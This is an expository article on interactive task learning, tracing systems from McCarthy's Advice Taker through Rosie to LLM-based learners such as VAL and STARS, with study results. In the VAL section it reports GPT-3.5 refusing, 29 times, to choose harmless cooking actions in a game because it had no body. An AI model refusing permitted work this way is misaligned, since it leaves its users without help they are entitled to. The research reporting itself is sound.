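# Interactive Task Learning: Teaching Robots and Programs New Tasks by Instruction, Demonstration and Correction

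## What interactive task learning is and what a learner has to be taught

Interactive task learning is a field of artificial intelligence and robotics that studies machines that learn new tasks from a human teacher. The teacher explains the task, demonstrates it, or corrects or judges the machine's attempts, while the machine asks questions and tries things out. Some researchers work on robots and others on software agents, which are programs that act for a person in places such as a web browser or an email account. Both groups want to build machines that people can teach without knowing how to program.

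Suppose a household robot has to put away the groceries and can already recognise common products, grasp them and open cupboard doors. It does not know that in this house the milk goes in the refrigerator door and the flour in the pantry, that the onions stay out of the refrigerator, that nothing may rest on the eggs, or that the job is done only when the bags are empty and the doors are shut. These facts hold in one kitchen, so the manufacturer could not have built them in, and the owner has to teach them to the robot.

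Chai, Cakmak and Sidner, in *Teaching Robots New Tasks through Natural Interaction*, describe an imaginary couple with such a robot. A trained technician first drives it from room to room to build a map, and moves its arm to teach it how the cabinets open. The couple teach it the rest themselves by pointing and talking. They teach it, for example, that the waffle maker goes in the bottom cabinet next to the stove. When the wife tells the robot to grind an onion, it does not know the verb, so it asks, and she breaks the action into steps: cut the onion in half, put the pieces in the blender and press the top button. After that, it can grind a carrot too.

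### Learning what a task is and learning to do it better

In *Interactive Task Learning*, Laird, Gluck and colleagues (2017) set out the field's programme and defined the field by the learner's goal, which is to find out what a task consists of by talking and working with a person, not just to improve at a task it already has. The kitchen robot, for example, must find out what counts as "put away" before anyone can judge how fast or neatly it works.

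In most machine learning research, the researchers define the objects, the legal actions and the goal, and the program then learns to perform well. Laird and colleagues use chess to show what this leaves out. A program that plays on a physical board must set up the pieces, work out which moves are legal, know when it may castle and notice when the game has ended. A program that plays in a computer simulation receives a list of legal moves each turn, and the simulation handles the rest. This second program can play a legal game by picking moves at random. With practice it may play well, but it will never acquire a description of chess that it could pass on to a person. How much a program learns about a task therefore depends partly on how much of the task its environment handles.

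The line between what a task is and how to do it is not always sharp. One can learn the rules of chess without learning any strategy, but for a task like baking a chocolate cake, the two are intertwined, according to the same article.

In *Framing the Problem of Interactive Task Learning*, Mitchell, Garrod and colleagues start instead from a general definition of learning. They define a learning problem as a triple ⟨P, T, E⟩, in which an agent improves its performance P at a task T through experience E. It becomes interactive task learning when E consists of "sensing, effecting, and communicating interactions" between the agent, its world and, crucially, other agents in that world. In the groceries example, T is putting the shopping away, P might be the number of items in their proper places minus the number broken, and E is all the interactions between the robot, the kitchen and the owner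 during the lesson.

These definitions differ slightly. If the robot already knows where everything goes and the owner only praises it for stacking tins neatly, Mitchell and colleagues' definition covers the lesson, but the 2017 article's definition, read strictly, does not. Mitchell and colleagues' triple also treats P as given, whereas in a real kitchen the robot also has to find out what the owner considers a good job. Together, the definitions cover learning what a task is and learning how to do it, both through back-and-forth with a teacher.

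Researchers have since also made the roles of teacher and learner less fixed. The Strüngmann Forum's 2019 volume *Interactive Task Learning*, which includes the Mitchell chapter, allows either role to be filled by a human or a machine. *From Interactive to Co-Constructive Task Learning* (2023) proposes that research focus on how robots and non-expert users construct the task together. In most of the work, though, a person teaches a machine.

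### From the Advice Taker to a named field

The ambition is about as old as artificial intelligence. In November 1958, at a symposium in Teddington, England, John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, draw conclusions from them, and carry out any conclusion that took the form of a command. McCarthy and Minsky described it in a progress report as a system for instructing a computer in declarative sentences as well as imperative ones. A person could state a fact, such as "the flour is in the pantry", and the program would work out what followed. The advice would be about tasks that the program already knew.

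Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1972) carried out typed English commands in a simulated world of blocks and learned definitions of composite concepts. Laird and colleagues say it did not learn tasks, while Huffman and Laird, in *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, credit it with a little rote learning, in which it turned sentences directly into descriptions of a goal. These accounts are largely compatible, because a goal is only one component of a task's definition, and SHRDLU could store a goal without learning a whole new task.

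According to the 2017 article, the first real attempt at task learning was UNDERSTAND, a program that Herbert Simon and John Hayes described in 1976. It was meant to extract the actions and goals from written puzzles that shared the structure of the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The researchers simulated much of the translation by hand, the program did not converse with a teacher, and nobody applied it to other problems.

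Carnegie Mellon University began a more ambitious project in 1975. Rychener, Forgy and colleagues describe it in *Problems in Building an Instructable Production System* (1977). The system started with a kernel of about 200 if-then rules that could read restricted English, turn it into further rules and act in an abstract workshop that made goods from raw materials. It was to learn everything else from instruction. The researchers expected difficulties because the teacher could watch the system and talk to it but could not look inside, and might bring up any topic, from a specific task to how to plan. The project failed, and Laird and colleagues attributed this largely to the lack of a general way to represent a task.

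Instructo-Soar, which Huffman and Laird presented in 1995, got much further by working inside Soar, a cognitive architecture (a general framework of memory, decision-making and learning meant to serve many tasks). In a typical lesson in its simulated robot world, the teacher told the program to push a green button. The program replied that this was new and asked how. The teacher told it to move to the grey table, then to move above the button. It did not know how to do that from where it stood, so the teacher told it to raise its arm. Teachers could break a job into subtasks however they liked. This freedom matters because, by Huffman and Laird's calculation, more than 400 different sequences of instructions could teach a procedure of only seven basic actions.

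Deciding what to remember was the harder problem. Huffman and Laird give the example of an agent that learns to block open an office door. The teacher tells it to pick up a red block and drop it by the door. An agent that memorises the instruction will always look for a red block, when any object heavy enough to hold the door, say over five pounds, would do. Instructo-Soar therefore used what it already knew to try to prove that each step led towards the goal, and kept only the features that the proof needed. It learned new procedures from a single lesson this way, but it could not cope with wrong knowledge, and it took instruction only when it had got stuck and asked.

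A parallel line of work relied much less on sentences. In programming by demonstration, a term from the mid-1980s, the user performs a task and the computer generalises from the recording. The macro recorder in an office program is the simplest case. Factory robots had long used a cruder version, in which an operator moved the arm through a series of positions and the robot played them back. This worked as long as the parts never varied. Later systems such as PLOW, for web tasks, and LIA, for email, combined demonstration with conversation, but they could learn only tasks that consist of a sequence of actions.

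The field got its name at a workshop in Ann Arbor, Michigan, on May 12–13, 2014. The organisers had called the subject "taskability", but the participants agreed on "interactive task learning". Grantome's copy of the US National Science Foundation grant record lists eleven participants and a cost of $13,510. All eleven co-wrote the 2017 article.

### Three ways to formulate a task

The 1975 project may have failed because it lacked a general task representation. The contents of such a representation would depend on how the task is formulated. Laird, Mohan and colleagues, in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, distinguish three formulations, each of which requires the teacher to supply different knowledge. A task may mix them.

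A *problem space*, in Allen Newell's sense, consists of states of the world and operators that change one state into another. A problem adds starting states, goal states and any constraints on the path between them. In the grocery example, the start is full bags on the counter, the operators are the robot's movements, the goal is every item in its place, and one constraint is that nothing rests on the eggs at any time. A learner with this knowledge can search for its own solution, even if the bags hold different things next week. This suits a teacher who knows the desired result but cannot explain how to reach it, or finds explaining it tedious. Advice such as "start with the frozen food" helps the search but is not part of the problem's definition.

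A *procedure* tells the learner what to do and when. Laird and colleagues use the example of a four-layer key lime cake. Most people can follow the recipe, but few could find the steps by searching through everything one can do with flour, eggs and limes, because they have no usable definition of the finished cake and no model of the chemistry of baking. A learner taught a procedure may not need a description of the goal, since it can assume that correct steps achieve it. But a robot that knows the grocery task only as a list of steps does not know why it performs each one, so it may be unable to continue after a small change to the task, an interruption or a dropped carton.

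In an *optimisation* the learner must also make some quantity as large or as small as possible. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route that visits every city on a map. The grocery task becomes an optimisation once the owner adds "in as few trips as you can". The teacher then has to convey the goal, the constraints and what to measure. Exact solutions can take an extremely long time to compute, so in practice a learner often uses the quantity as a rough guide and settles for a good answer.

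A teacher can present the same task as a series of steps or as a goal. The teacher might tell a robot to open the pantry, move the plate inside and close the pantry, or say only that the plate should end up in the pantry with the door closed. Rosie, the robot agent Laird and colleagues base their examples on, can start from either. Given the steps, it works out a description of the goal, possibly with the teacher's help, and then examines why the steps achieved it.

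Some goals have no end state of this kind. Laird and colleagues mention tasks that keep the world within bounds, such as patrolling a building, and tasks whose goal is inside the learner, such as finding out what somebody likes. An ordinary household instruction like "Never let us run out of milk" has no final state either, because the learner has to keep milk in stock indefinitely.

Chai and colleagues list four kinds of background a learner needs besides the task itself: the ability to perceive the relevant things, the ability to act on them, the meanings of words, and knowledge of how the world works. To understand a word, a robot has to link it to an object, relation or action in its surroundings, a step known as grounding, so that it can tell which shelf in front of its camera is "the top shelf". World knowledge is the easiest to overlook because people rarely mention it when they teach,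 such as the fact that water has to go in the pot before it can be boiled there, or that an object placed on top of another should usually be smaller and lighter.

Teacher and learner also need to know what knowledge they share. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of two people who each know which of two parked cars is electric. Unless each also knows that the other knows, they will describe the car by its colour rather than call it "the electric car". Mitchell and colleagues call this mutual knowledge common ground. An owner who says "put it on the usual shelf" is relying on common ground that may not exist.

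### What words, demonstrations, interventions and judgements convey

A *policy* is the rule by which a learner picks an action from what it observes. Chai and colleagues write it π(s) → a, where s is the state the learner perceives (a carton of milk in the bag, the refrigerator closed) and a is the action it takes (open the refrigerator). A *rollout* is one attempt at the task using the learner's own policy, such as unpacking one whole bag. A *reward function* assigns each situation or action a number for how desirable it is, for example one point for each item in its place and minus ten for a broken egg. In *reinforcement learning*, the learner performs many rollouts and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more reward.

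The learner must turn the teacher's input into data that a learning method can use. Chai and colleagues describe three forms of such data. Goal examples pair states with values, (s, v), as when the owner points to a well-packed shelf and approves. Execution examples pair states with actions, (s, a), and the learner can learn a policy directly from them. Execution evaluations attach a value to what the learner did in a given state, (s, a, v). The teacher can also specify part of the task directly, without examples, if the learner can translate the specification into its own representation.

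Mitchell and colleagues distinguish teaching in the task environment (the objects that the task involves) from teaching through the communication channel (words, pointing, nods). In their example, a robot has put a fork on the wrong side of a plate. The teacher can correct the robot in the task environment by moving the fork, or through the channel by saying "put the fork to the left of the plate". Both are corrections in the broad sense of signals about what the learner should have done instead. An *intervention* is a correction in which the teacher temporarily takes control of the robot. *Evaluative feedback* is only a judgement, such as good, bad or better than last time, and doesn't include what to do instead.

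| Channel | In the kitchen | Conveys well | Conveys badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Milk goes in the refrigerator. Put the rest away in any order." | Goals, conditions, exceptions, freedom of order | Exact movements; anything the learner has no grounded words for |
| Demonstration | The teacher guides the robot's arm as it slides a carton onto a shelf | How to grip and move; what a finished shelf looks like | Which details matter, what is forbidden, whether the order counts |
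| Intervention | The teacher takes over the arm as it lowers a tin onto the eggs, steers it to the cupboard and lets go | The right action in a situation that the learner itself got into | The reason for the change, and how widely it applies |
| Evaluative feedback | "Good" after a tidy shelf, "bad" after a crushed loaf | Whether the teacher wanted the result, at little effort | What to do instead, and which action the judgement refers to |

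Order shows the contrast between the first two rows most clearly. A teacher who demonstrates putting away six items has to use one of 720 possible sequences, and nothing in the recording shows that the sequence is arbitrary. More demonstrations in different orders would help, but telling the robot "in any order" is enough. Demonstrations are also a weak way to teach prohibitions because, as Laird and colleagues point out, a learner that sees only correct behaviour has trouble working out what would have been illegal. A robot might watch a hundred correct unpackings and never learn the rule about the eggs.

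Movements are easier to demonstrate than to describe. Few people could say how far to tilt a carton to get it past the shelf above, but anyone can guide a robot's arm through the motion. In *Interaction for Task Instruction and Learning*, Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues therefore suggest physical guidance for basic actions and language for high-level tasks whose steps are only partly ordered.

Evaluative feedback requires the least from the teacher and is the easiest to misread. In the computer game *Black and White*, which Laird and colleagues cite, players trained a creature by rewarding or punishing it. They had to wait for it to do something relevant and then react at once, because the creature linked a slightly late reward to whatever it had done next. An intervention avoids some of these problems because the teacher supplies the better action on the spot. But if the owner steers a robot's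 arm away from the eggs, the robot could conclude that tins belong in cupboards, that eggs are fragile, or only that this tin should not go there.

Teachers rarely use only one method, and combining methods can work better than using one alone. For example, a person might lay a table to show how it should look and add that the salt and pepper can go anywhere in the middle. The learner sees the arrangement in the demonstration and learns from the comment that the exact position of the salt and pepper doesn't matter.

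### The desiderata of 2017, and the place of neural networks

The 2017 article turned the founding definition into a list of properties that a complete interactive task learner should have. These properties concern how the learner learns, how well it then performs, and what it is like to teach.

Laird and colleagues ask for generality, effectiveness and efficiency in learning. The learner should handle many kinds of task, and many kinds of knowledge within each, from the few examples a human has the patience to give. It should also learn quickly, because processing that takes minutes, or even seconds, disrupts the lesson and annoys the teacher, and because the learner needs each new piece of knowledge for the next step. Its accumulated knowledge must not slow it down as it learns more tasks.

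The learner should know when a task is appropriate, carry it out within the constraints, and recognise success or failure. Eventually it should perform the task almost as efficiently as a program written by hand. An untrained person should be able to teach it with ordinary language, gestures, sketches and simple demonstrations, and to make mistakes without ruining the lesson. The teacher should also be able to form an accurate picture of what the learner already knows, so as not to explain it again. Teaching should take roughly as much effort as it does between people. Particular uses may add requirements to this list, such as safety, since a machine that anyone can teach can be taught to misbehave, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay was.

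No approach at the time came close to meeting every requirement. Conventional programs performed well but did not learn new tasks. Robots that learned from demonstration performed well on the tasks they were shown, but these were of few types. Interactive learners could learn several tasks, but they were less efficient than hand-written programs and not yet easy to teach.

Laird and colleagues left deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) and reinforcement learning out of this comparison. Both required massive training, and they concluded that these were not the core methods for interactive task learning. A learner that has to learn from every remark cannot wait for a large dataset or thousands of rollouts. They thought such methods could help refine a task the learner had already understood, and they granted that deep learning was effective for some aspects of tasks.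 But they doubted whether it could efficiently acquire the many different kinds of knowledge that a new task involves.

Large models have since reopened the question. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text that reads and writes language. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written command into robot movements. Developers do the massive training for both before the teacher starts. An owner can then type that onions stay out of the refrigerator, and an LLM that plans the robot's work can apply the rule to the next bag with no further training. The 2017 argument was that networks were ill suited to this kind of immediate use. But unless some part of the system stores the rule beyond the current conversation, the robot will have lost it by next week's shopping, and the desiderata include knowledge that accumulates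 from one task to the next.

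## Teaching a task in words

A robot told to keep onions out of the refrigerator should still do so next week. Rosie (RObotic Soar Instructable Entity), an agent built in the Soar architecture, remembers what it is taught by turning each lesson into permanent if-then rules. *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan and Laird, 2014) describes one lesson in full. Rosie controls a robotic arm above a table that stands in for a kitchen, with small foam blocks as groceries and four locations: a pantry, a stove, a table and a garbage bin. The teacher types to Rosie in a chat window.

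### A lesson with Rosie

The teacher types "Store the red cylinder." Rosie has never met the verb "store".

Rosie grounds the familiar words first. For "red" and "cylinder", it looks up the matching colour and shape, then looks for an object that has both. If it did not know "red", it would say so and ask the teacher to show it some red objects. Prepositions also have to connect to something Rosie can perceive. Its vision system measures how objects line up along three axes and how far apart they are, and Rosie learns a phrase such as "to the right of" as a combination of these measurements.

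Learning the verb "store" takes more work. *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Kirk and Laird, 2016) traces what happens in Rosie's memory. Rosie searches for a task that goes with "store" plus one object and finds nothing. It creates an entry for the new task, with an empty slot for the object, and tries to carry the task out anyway. It gets stuck at once because the entry contains no goal. This is an impasse in Soar's terminology. All of Rosie's questions come from impasses, when it works out which piece of knowledge is missing and asks for it. Here it asks what the goal is, and the teacher replies that the red cylinder is in the pantry and the pantry is closed.

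Rosie stores this goal in a general form:

in(*o*, pantry) ∧ closed(pantry)

Here *o* is the empty slot. Rosie decides what to generalise by checking whether the teacher mentioned it in the original command. The command included the cylinder, so Rosie treats it as replaceable by another object. The pantry came up only in the description of the goal, so Rosie treats it as a fixed part of what "store" means.

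Next, Rosie looks for a plan. It has a model of each basic action's effects, so it can simulate actions without performing them. It first checks whether any single action reaches the goal, then any pair, and so on up to a preset depth. If it finds nothing, it asks the teacher what to do next. In this lesson the teacher tells it to open the pantry, move the cylinder there and close the pantry, and Rosie carries out each instruction as it arrives.

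Most of the learning happens after the task is over. Rosie recalls the lesson's starting situation, replays the actions in simulation, and works out why each one helped. As Rosie reasons, Soar tracks the facts used and compiles them into a new rule, a process called chunking. One such rule is roughly "if the task is to store *o*, *o* is in the pantry, and the pantry is open, then close the pantry." The rule does not mention red or cylinders because the explanation did not depend on color or shape. This general method, called explanation-based learning, lets Rosie learn from one example where a statistical method would need many.

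The next time the teacher asks Rosie to store something, the rules fire and Rosie needs no help. If the pantry is already open, Rosie does not open it again. Rosie also leaves unnecessary steps out of what it learns. Mohan and colleagues describe a teacher who teaches Rosie to move a cylinder to the garbage by having it put the cylinder in the pantry, pick it up again and put it in the garbage. Rosie learns only to pick the object up and put it in the garbage.

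Instructo-Soar already learned in a similar way. Huffman and Laird report that it learned from a single lesson, but Mohan and Laird write that it learned a task piecemeal and needed *n* instructed performances for a task with *n* actions, because it could not replay and explain a whole lesson afterwards. It also could not combine the teacher's instructions with its own search for a plan.

Search saves the teacher effort but takes computing time. Storing an object takes four basic actions (open, pick up, put down, close). When Mohan and Laird let Rosie search four actions ahead, it found the whole plan from the goal alone and never asked what to do next. With no search, it relied on the teacher for every step. They also tested how well the lessons generalised, mostly in simulation, by giving Rosie randomly chosen commands from 16 possible starting states. After six attempts at "place", which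 allowed 128 different commands, Rosie needed only one interaction per attempt.

According to Laird and colleagues, Rosie's designers give it its basic actions, the knowledge that objects have a colour, a size and a shape, and some primitive spatial relations. It also starts with a parser for a limited form of English. It has learned over forty simple games and puzzles, such as tic-tac-toe and the Tower of Hanoi, along with household tasks such as cooking and storing, and navigation tasks such as delivering or fetching an object. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) later put the number of games and puzzles at over 60. Rosie uses what it learns in one task to learn others. Once it knows "place", for example, it needs fewer instructions to learn "store" or "stack". *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words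 with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2012) points out that the teacher can also check what Rosie knows by asking it questions.

### Learning a goal or learning the steps

Storing a cylinder suits this method because it has an end state that Rosie can describe and plan towards. The 2014 version could learn only tasks of this kind. In *Interactively Learning a Blend of Goal-Based and Procedural Tasks*, Mininger and Laird (2018) extended Rosie to tasks that a teacher can describe only as a list of steps, and to tasks that combine such steps with goals.

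Their example of a goal-based task is "Discard the soda", taught to a mobile robot. The teacher says that the goal is for the soda to be in the garbage and gives one instruction, to pick up the soda. Rosie works out the other two steps, approaching the garbage and putting the soda in it. Because Rosie has been given the goal, it can work out the steps again if it cannot see the garbage the next time, and add one to find it.

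Leading a tour of a building is different because nothing in the building has changed at the end, so the teacher has no final state to describe. The robot drives to the main office and says what it is, then drives to the copy room and says what that is for. When Rosie asks for the goal or the first subtask, the teacher starts listing steps instead. Rosie stores them as an ordered list of subgoals, each of which is to carry out one step.

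Rosie decides which form to use by working backwards through the lesson, trying to explain how each step leads to the goal. If it can, it learns a rule that applies whenever the same conditions hold. If it can't, because there is no goal or because it lacks knowledge of what the step does, it stores the step as something to do at that point in the task.

One task can therefore contain both steps the teacher gives and steps the robot plans itself. Mininger and Laird deleted Rosie's model of what picking something up does, then taught it to deliver a package to a person called David. Rosie could not plan past this gap, so it asked, and the teacher told it to pick up the package. It then planned to find David and give him the package. It stored "pick up the package" as a bare step and learned proper rules for everything after it. Later, when the teacher asked for a soda that was not in the room,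 Rosie treated the bare step as a subgoal and worked out that it first had to find one.

Describing a goal is often quicker for the teacher than listing every step, but the designers then have to build accurate models of the learner's actions so that it can plan. A list of steps works even when the learner has no model of how a microwave works.

In 2018, Rosie still could not learn loops, conditional steps, or commands about groups of things, such as "all the red blocks". It could not learn to keep something in a certain state or to prevent something from happening. It also could not learn that "store" means putting milk in the refrigerator but cereal in the pantry, which an owner needs to teach a robot that puts away groceries. The workaround was to use a different verb for each variation.

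### The limits of restricted English

A teacher also had to use phrasing that Rosie could parse. Its designers wrote its grammar by hand, and it understood only a subset of English. This restriction mattered little for "Open the pantry", but it made teaching the rules of a game much more awkward. When a teacher explained the 8-puzzle (a sliding-tile puzzle), Rosie asked for a verb associated with a legal action, then for each parameter of the action, then for the conditions on each parameter. One answer in the lesson that Mohan and colleagues print is "the block is in 3", where 3 means the third parameter. This is close to programming, and a person would need training to do it.

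*VAL* (Lawley and MacLellan, 2024) argues that this problem affected nearly all earlier systems that learned from language. People can phrase the same instruction in very many ways, with synonyms, pronouns, slips and typing errors, but a hand-written parser handles only the forms its designers thought of. In practice, the paper says, such systems worked only with people in the lab who knew the right syntax. This falls well short of the 2017 requirement that an untrained person be able to teach in ordinary language.

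### VAL: a language model as the parser

Lawley and MacLellan's system, VAL (Verbal Apprentice Learner), uses an LLM to understand the teacher's sentences and a conventional program for everything else. They tested it in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which players prepare food in a kitchen. VAL starts with just two actions, moving to an object and pressing the space bar.

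Suppose the teacher types "Cook an onion." VAL first has the LLM split the command into steps, put them in order, and replace pronouns with the things they refer to. This command has only one step. VAL then has the LLM match the step to a known action or report that none fits. None fits here, so VAL asks the teacher, "How do I cook an onion?"

The teacher answers that VAL should get an onion, put it in the pot and turn the pot on. VAL runs the same procedure on this answer and gets three steps. It has no procedure for getting an onion either, so it asks again, and the teacher tells it to go to the onion and hit space. VAL can match both steps to its basic actions. For the first, it also grounds the word "onion" by having the LLM choose the matching object from the list of objects in the game. VAL keeps asking until it has reduced every step to actions it can already perform.

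The LLM sometimes matches a step to an action that is related but wrong. For example, it might choose "move to" for "get an onion", since getting an onion involves going to it. To catch such errors, VAL has the LLM turn the chosen action back into a sentence, here "move to the onion", and then judge whether this means the same as what the teacher said. If it doesn't, VAL treats the step as new and asks how to do it.

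VAL stores the result as a *hierarchical task network* (HTN), a tree that breaks each task into subtasks, down to basic actions. The LLM also selects which objects in the new task can vary, so a lesson on getting an onion should work for a tomato too. VAL then carries out the task without the LLM. Lawley and MacLellan also tried using the LLM for the whole job, but it generated plausible steps, such as washing the knife, that the game does not allow.

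VAL is much easier to talk to than Rosie, but what it learns is simpler. It stores each task as a sequence of steps (a procedure, in Mininger and Laird's terms), with no description of the goal and no conditions on when to perform each step.

In the user study, twelve people each tried to teach VAL to make onion soup, from picking up the onion to delivering the finished dish. Nine succeeded, two got VAL to cook the soup but not to plate or deliver it, and one made no progress. Software crashes stopped two of the other three. All twelve had at least "a lot" of programming experience, so the study provides little evidence about untrained teachers, the intended users of interactive task learning.

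VAL asked the participants to approve or correct most of the LLM's decisions, so Lawley and MacLellan could measure how often each part worked. The participants approved 93% of the ways VAL split up their commands, 88% of its choices of object and 81% of its decisions about what to generalise. They approved 82% of its matches between steps and known actions with GPT-3.5, and 97% with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 also sometimes refused to choose cooking actions on the grounds that it had no body. VAL's program detected these refusals and sent the model reprimands until it answered. This happened 29 times in the study, always with GPT-3.5.

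In the study, these approvals replaced the paraphrase check. Lawley and MacLellan worked out afterwards that the check would have accepted 79% of the correct matches and rejected 99% of the wrong ones. They estimate that it could remove about four fifths of the requests to confirm a match.

In *Improving Interface Design in Interactive Task Learning for Hierarchical Tasks*, Zhou and MacLellan (2024) counted an average of 45 confirmations per pot of soup in the study's logs. One participant found them helpful but tedious. Ten of the twelve participants used the undo button, but it was of limited use to someone who noticed a mistake late, because they also had to undo the correct instructions that followed.

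In the logs, how people explained a task also affected what VAL learned. Eight participants started with the name of the task and broke it down, three started with the details, and one started in the middle. Starting with the details sometimes produced a long list of movements and key presses with no subtasks. VAL could make soup from such a list, but it had not learned a separate "get an onion" task that it could reuse in another recipe. Five participants also began typing commands that looked like code, such as "make(onion, pot)", apparently because VAL displayed its knowledge that way, but VAL was bad at understanding them. Zhou and MacLellan proposed a redesign that shows the task as an editable tree, describes actions in plain English and asks for higher-level tasks when the tree is too flat, but they had not yet tested it with users.

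### STARS: a language model as a source of goals

VAL made instructions easier to give, but the teacher still had to give all of them. In their 2022 experiments, Kirk and colleagues counted the words needed to teach a descendant of Rosie to tidy an office kitchen with 30 objects. By then a teacher could give the agent a different goal for each type of object, such as putting plastic bottles in the bin, which avoided the earlier problem with "store". Teaching by instruction alone took 757 words. Letting the agent search for its own plans reduced the total only to 603, because most of the words described goals.

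An LLM's training text includes a great deal about where things go in kitchens, so the researchers had the agent ask GPT-3 for the goals as well. This reduced the teacher's input to 360 words, many of them "yes" or "no". But when the agent accepted GPT-3's most likely answer without asking anyone, it achieved only 54% of the goals. It tried to close a recycling bin that had no lid, for example, and put empty bottles and cans in the refrigerator.

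Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, dealt with this by having the agent check the answers before using them. Their method is called STARS, for Search Tree, Analyze and Repair, and Selection. For each object it sees, the agent does the following:

1. It sends the LLM a prompt with the task, the object and its location, and collects several likely answers instead of one.
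2. It simulates what would happen if it used each answer. It checks whether it can parse the sentence, whether it can see everything the sentence mentions, and whether it can do what the goal requires. A dish rack cannot go in a cabinet, for instance, if the robot can't pick up the rack.
3. When an answer fails, it tells the LLM why, with a message such as "No. Cannot see a cabinet", and collects a new set of answers.
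4. It gives the LLM a numbered list of the answers that passed and asks which is the most reasonable.
5. It puts that answer to the teacher as a yes/no question. For a mug in the dish rack, it might ask whether the goal is for the mug to be in the cupboard with the door closed. If the teacher says no, it offers the next best answer, and if the teacher rejects them all, it asks for the goal.

The researchers tested STARS on a simulated robot with three tasks: tidying a kitchen, storing groceries and organising an office. The agent had to learn goals for 58 objects in total. GPT-3 proposed and repaired the goals, and GPT-4 chose between them. The baseline used the earlier prompting method, without the checks and repairs.

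| Task | Objects | Goals achieved without oversight: baseline | Goals achieved without oversight: STARS | Teacher's words with oversight: baseline | Teacher's words with oversight: STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy kitchen | 35 | 52.5% | 77.5% | 403 | 127 |
| Store groceries | 15 | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92 | 44 |
| Organise office | 12 | 35.7% | 92.9% | 184 | 60 |

With a teacher's oversight, both methods achieved 100% of the goals, but STARS needed 52 to 68% fewer words. This understates the difference, because the totals include the words needed to name the tasks and subtasks, 76 of them in the kitchen. Without those, the teacher's words in the kitchen fell from 327 to 51, each a separate answer of "yes" or "no". The number of responses fell much less, from 78 to 51. STARS therefore makes each response easier, but the teacher still has to be there and pay attention.

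The results depended heavily on checking GPT-3's answers. In the kitchen, more than 70% of the answers were unusable, compared with 58% for the groceries and 85% in the office. Collecting more answers without checking them did not help, and it made the office result worse.

The kitchen result without oversight was lower for a different reason. All the goals the agent used there were reasonable, but some were not what this teacher wanted. The agent could not distinguish dirty mugs from clean ones, so it could not determine that the mugs on the table belonged in the dishwasher. When the researchers told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table or counter were dirty, that bottles and cans were empty, and that non-perishable food went in the pantry, the agent achieved 92.5% of the goals. A better language model would make fewer unusable suggestions, and today's models are far better than GPT-3.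 But no model can work out from general text whether a particular household keeps its cereal in the cupboard or the pantry, so someone has to provide that information.

### What stored knowledge buys, and what it costs

After a STARS lesson with oversight, the teacher could say "tidy kitchen" and the agent would achieve every goal without consulting the LLM or asking a question. Stored rules can also need much less computation. In *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*, Zhu and Simmons (2024) had GPT-4 write 27 if-then rules for a simulated kitchen robot while it practised, with no human teaching beyond a list of the kinds of task to learn. They compared this robot with one that asked GPT-4 what to do at every step. Both succeeded at nearly all their tasks. To slice an object, the robot that kept asking used about 103,000 tokens (the fragments of text that language models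 process), while the one with rules used none.

People can also read the rules, which makes faults easier to find. Zhu and Simmons's robot took 7.5 steps on average to clear the countertops, compared with 5.1 for its rival, because one rule required it to put each object in an *empty* cabinet or other container, so it kept looking for a new one. An owner who read that rule could see what to change. In a neural network, the same behavior would be spread over many weights.

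However, a permanent memory also keeps mistakes. The 2014 version of Rosie was designed on the assumption that its teacher never made mistakes, and in 2018 a teacher still could not correct or extend a procedure Rosie had learned.

The biggest drawback is how much the designers have to build first. A rule such as "if the pantry is open, close it" works only if the agent can already detect reliably that the pantry is open and can close it. Laird and colleagues say that Rosie's perception and movement have to be accurate enough for it to ignore uncertainty altogether, and that they restrict its surroundings to keep its view of the world stable. Rosie can combine the movements it has, but it cannot learn a new one from instructions. VAL depends on its designers' work in a simpler way, since they programmed the route-finding behind "move to". STARS ran in simulation, as did Zhu and Simmons's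 robot, and Zhu and Simmons expect a considerable gap between their results and a physical robot's. They also point out that their method works only for skills that somebody can put into words, which rules out sculpting, for example.

More recent work has automated more of the learning. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025) describes a learner that adds a new way to break down a task whenever it needs one, instead of waiting for a teacher to explain one. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, studied whether such a learner benefits from well-ordered lessons. In their method, an LLM solves small practice problems and a program checks each solution action by action. The program then turns the solutions into a series of exercises that starts with the simplest subtasks. In a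 delivery problem, the learner practises moving a package within a city and flying it between airports before it attempts the whole journey.

They compared this with learning on the job and with lessons designed by a human expert, in four planning domains. Without lessons, the learner failed on medium and large problems in the two harder domains, because it kept following wrong paths and used up its 30 LLM queries. The automatic lessons taught it most of what it needed, though in the two easier domains they used more tokens than they saved. The expert's lessons worked best in all four domains. After them, the learner solved every test problem without using the LLM, but designing the lessons took expertise and a lot of effort.

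Unlike either of these systems, the one in *SIL* (Nwankwo, Ellensohn and colleagues, 2025) talks with its teacher. The human and the agent adapt to each other, and the agent can ask for clarification, suggest alternatives and revise a plan together with the human. It keeps long-term memories of events and facts, and protects older knowledge from being overwritten as tasks change. It completed 90.4% of its tasks, which included following instructions and answering questions in simulation and on real robots.

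Xu and Muñoz-Avila's learner still receives each situation as a complete list of facts, about 50 in the small practice problems and up to about 2,000 in the largest tests. A robot in a kitchen has to produce such a list from camera images, and it also needs movements that no teacher could fully specify in words.

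## Teaching by demonstration, and why copying drifts off course

A robot can learn a movement from a recording of the teacher performing it. The recording has to pair what the robot observes at each moment with the action it should take. Some recording methods capture more of these observations and actions than others.

### Recording a demonstration

The most direct method is to take hold of the robot's arm and guide it through the task, which roboticists call kinaesthetic teaching. Sensors record the motion of the robot's own joints, so the robot can reach every recorded position. However, the camera images include the teacher's hands and body, which will be missing when the robot works alone. Force measurements also include the teacher's push, and guiding two arms at once is awkward.

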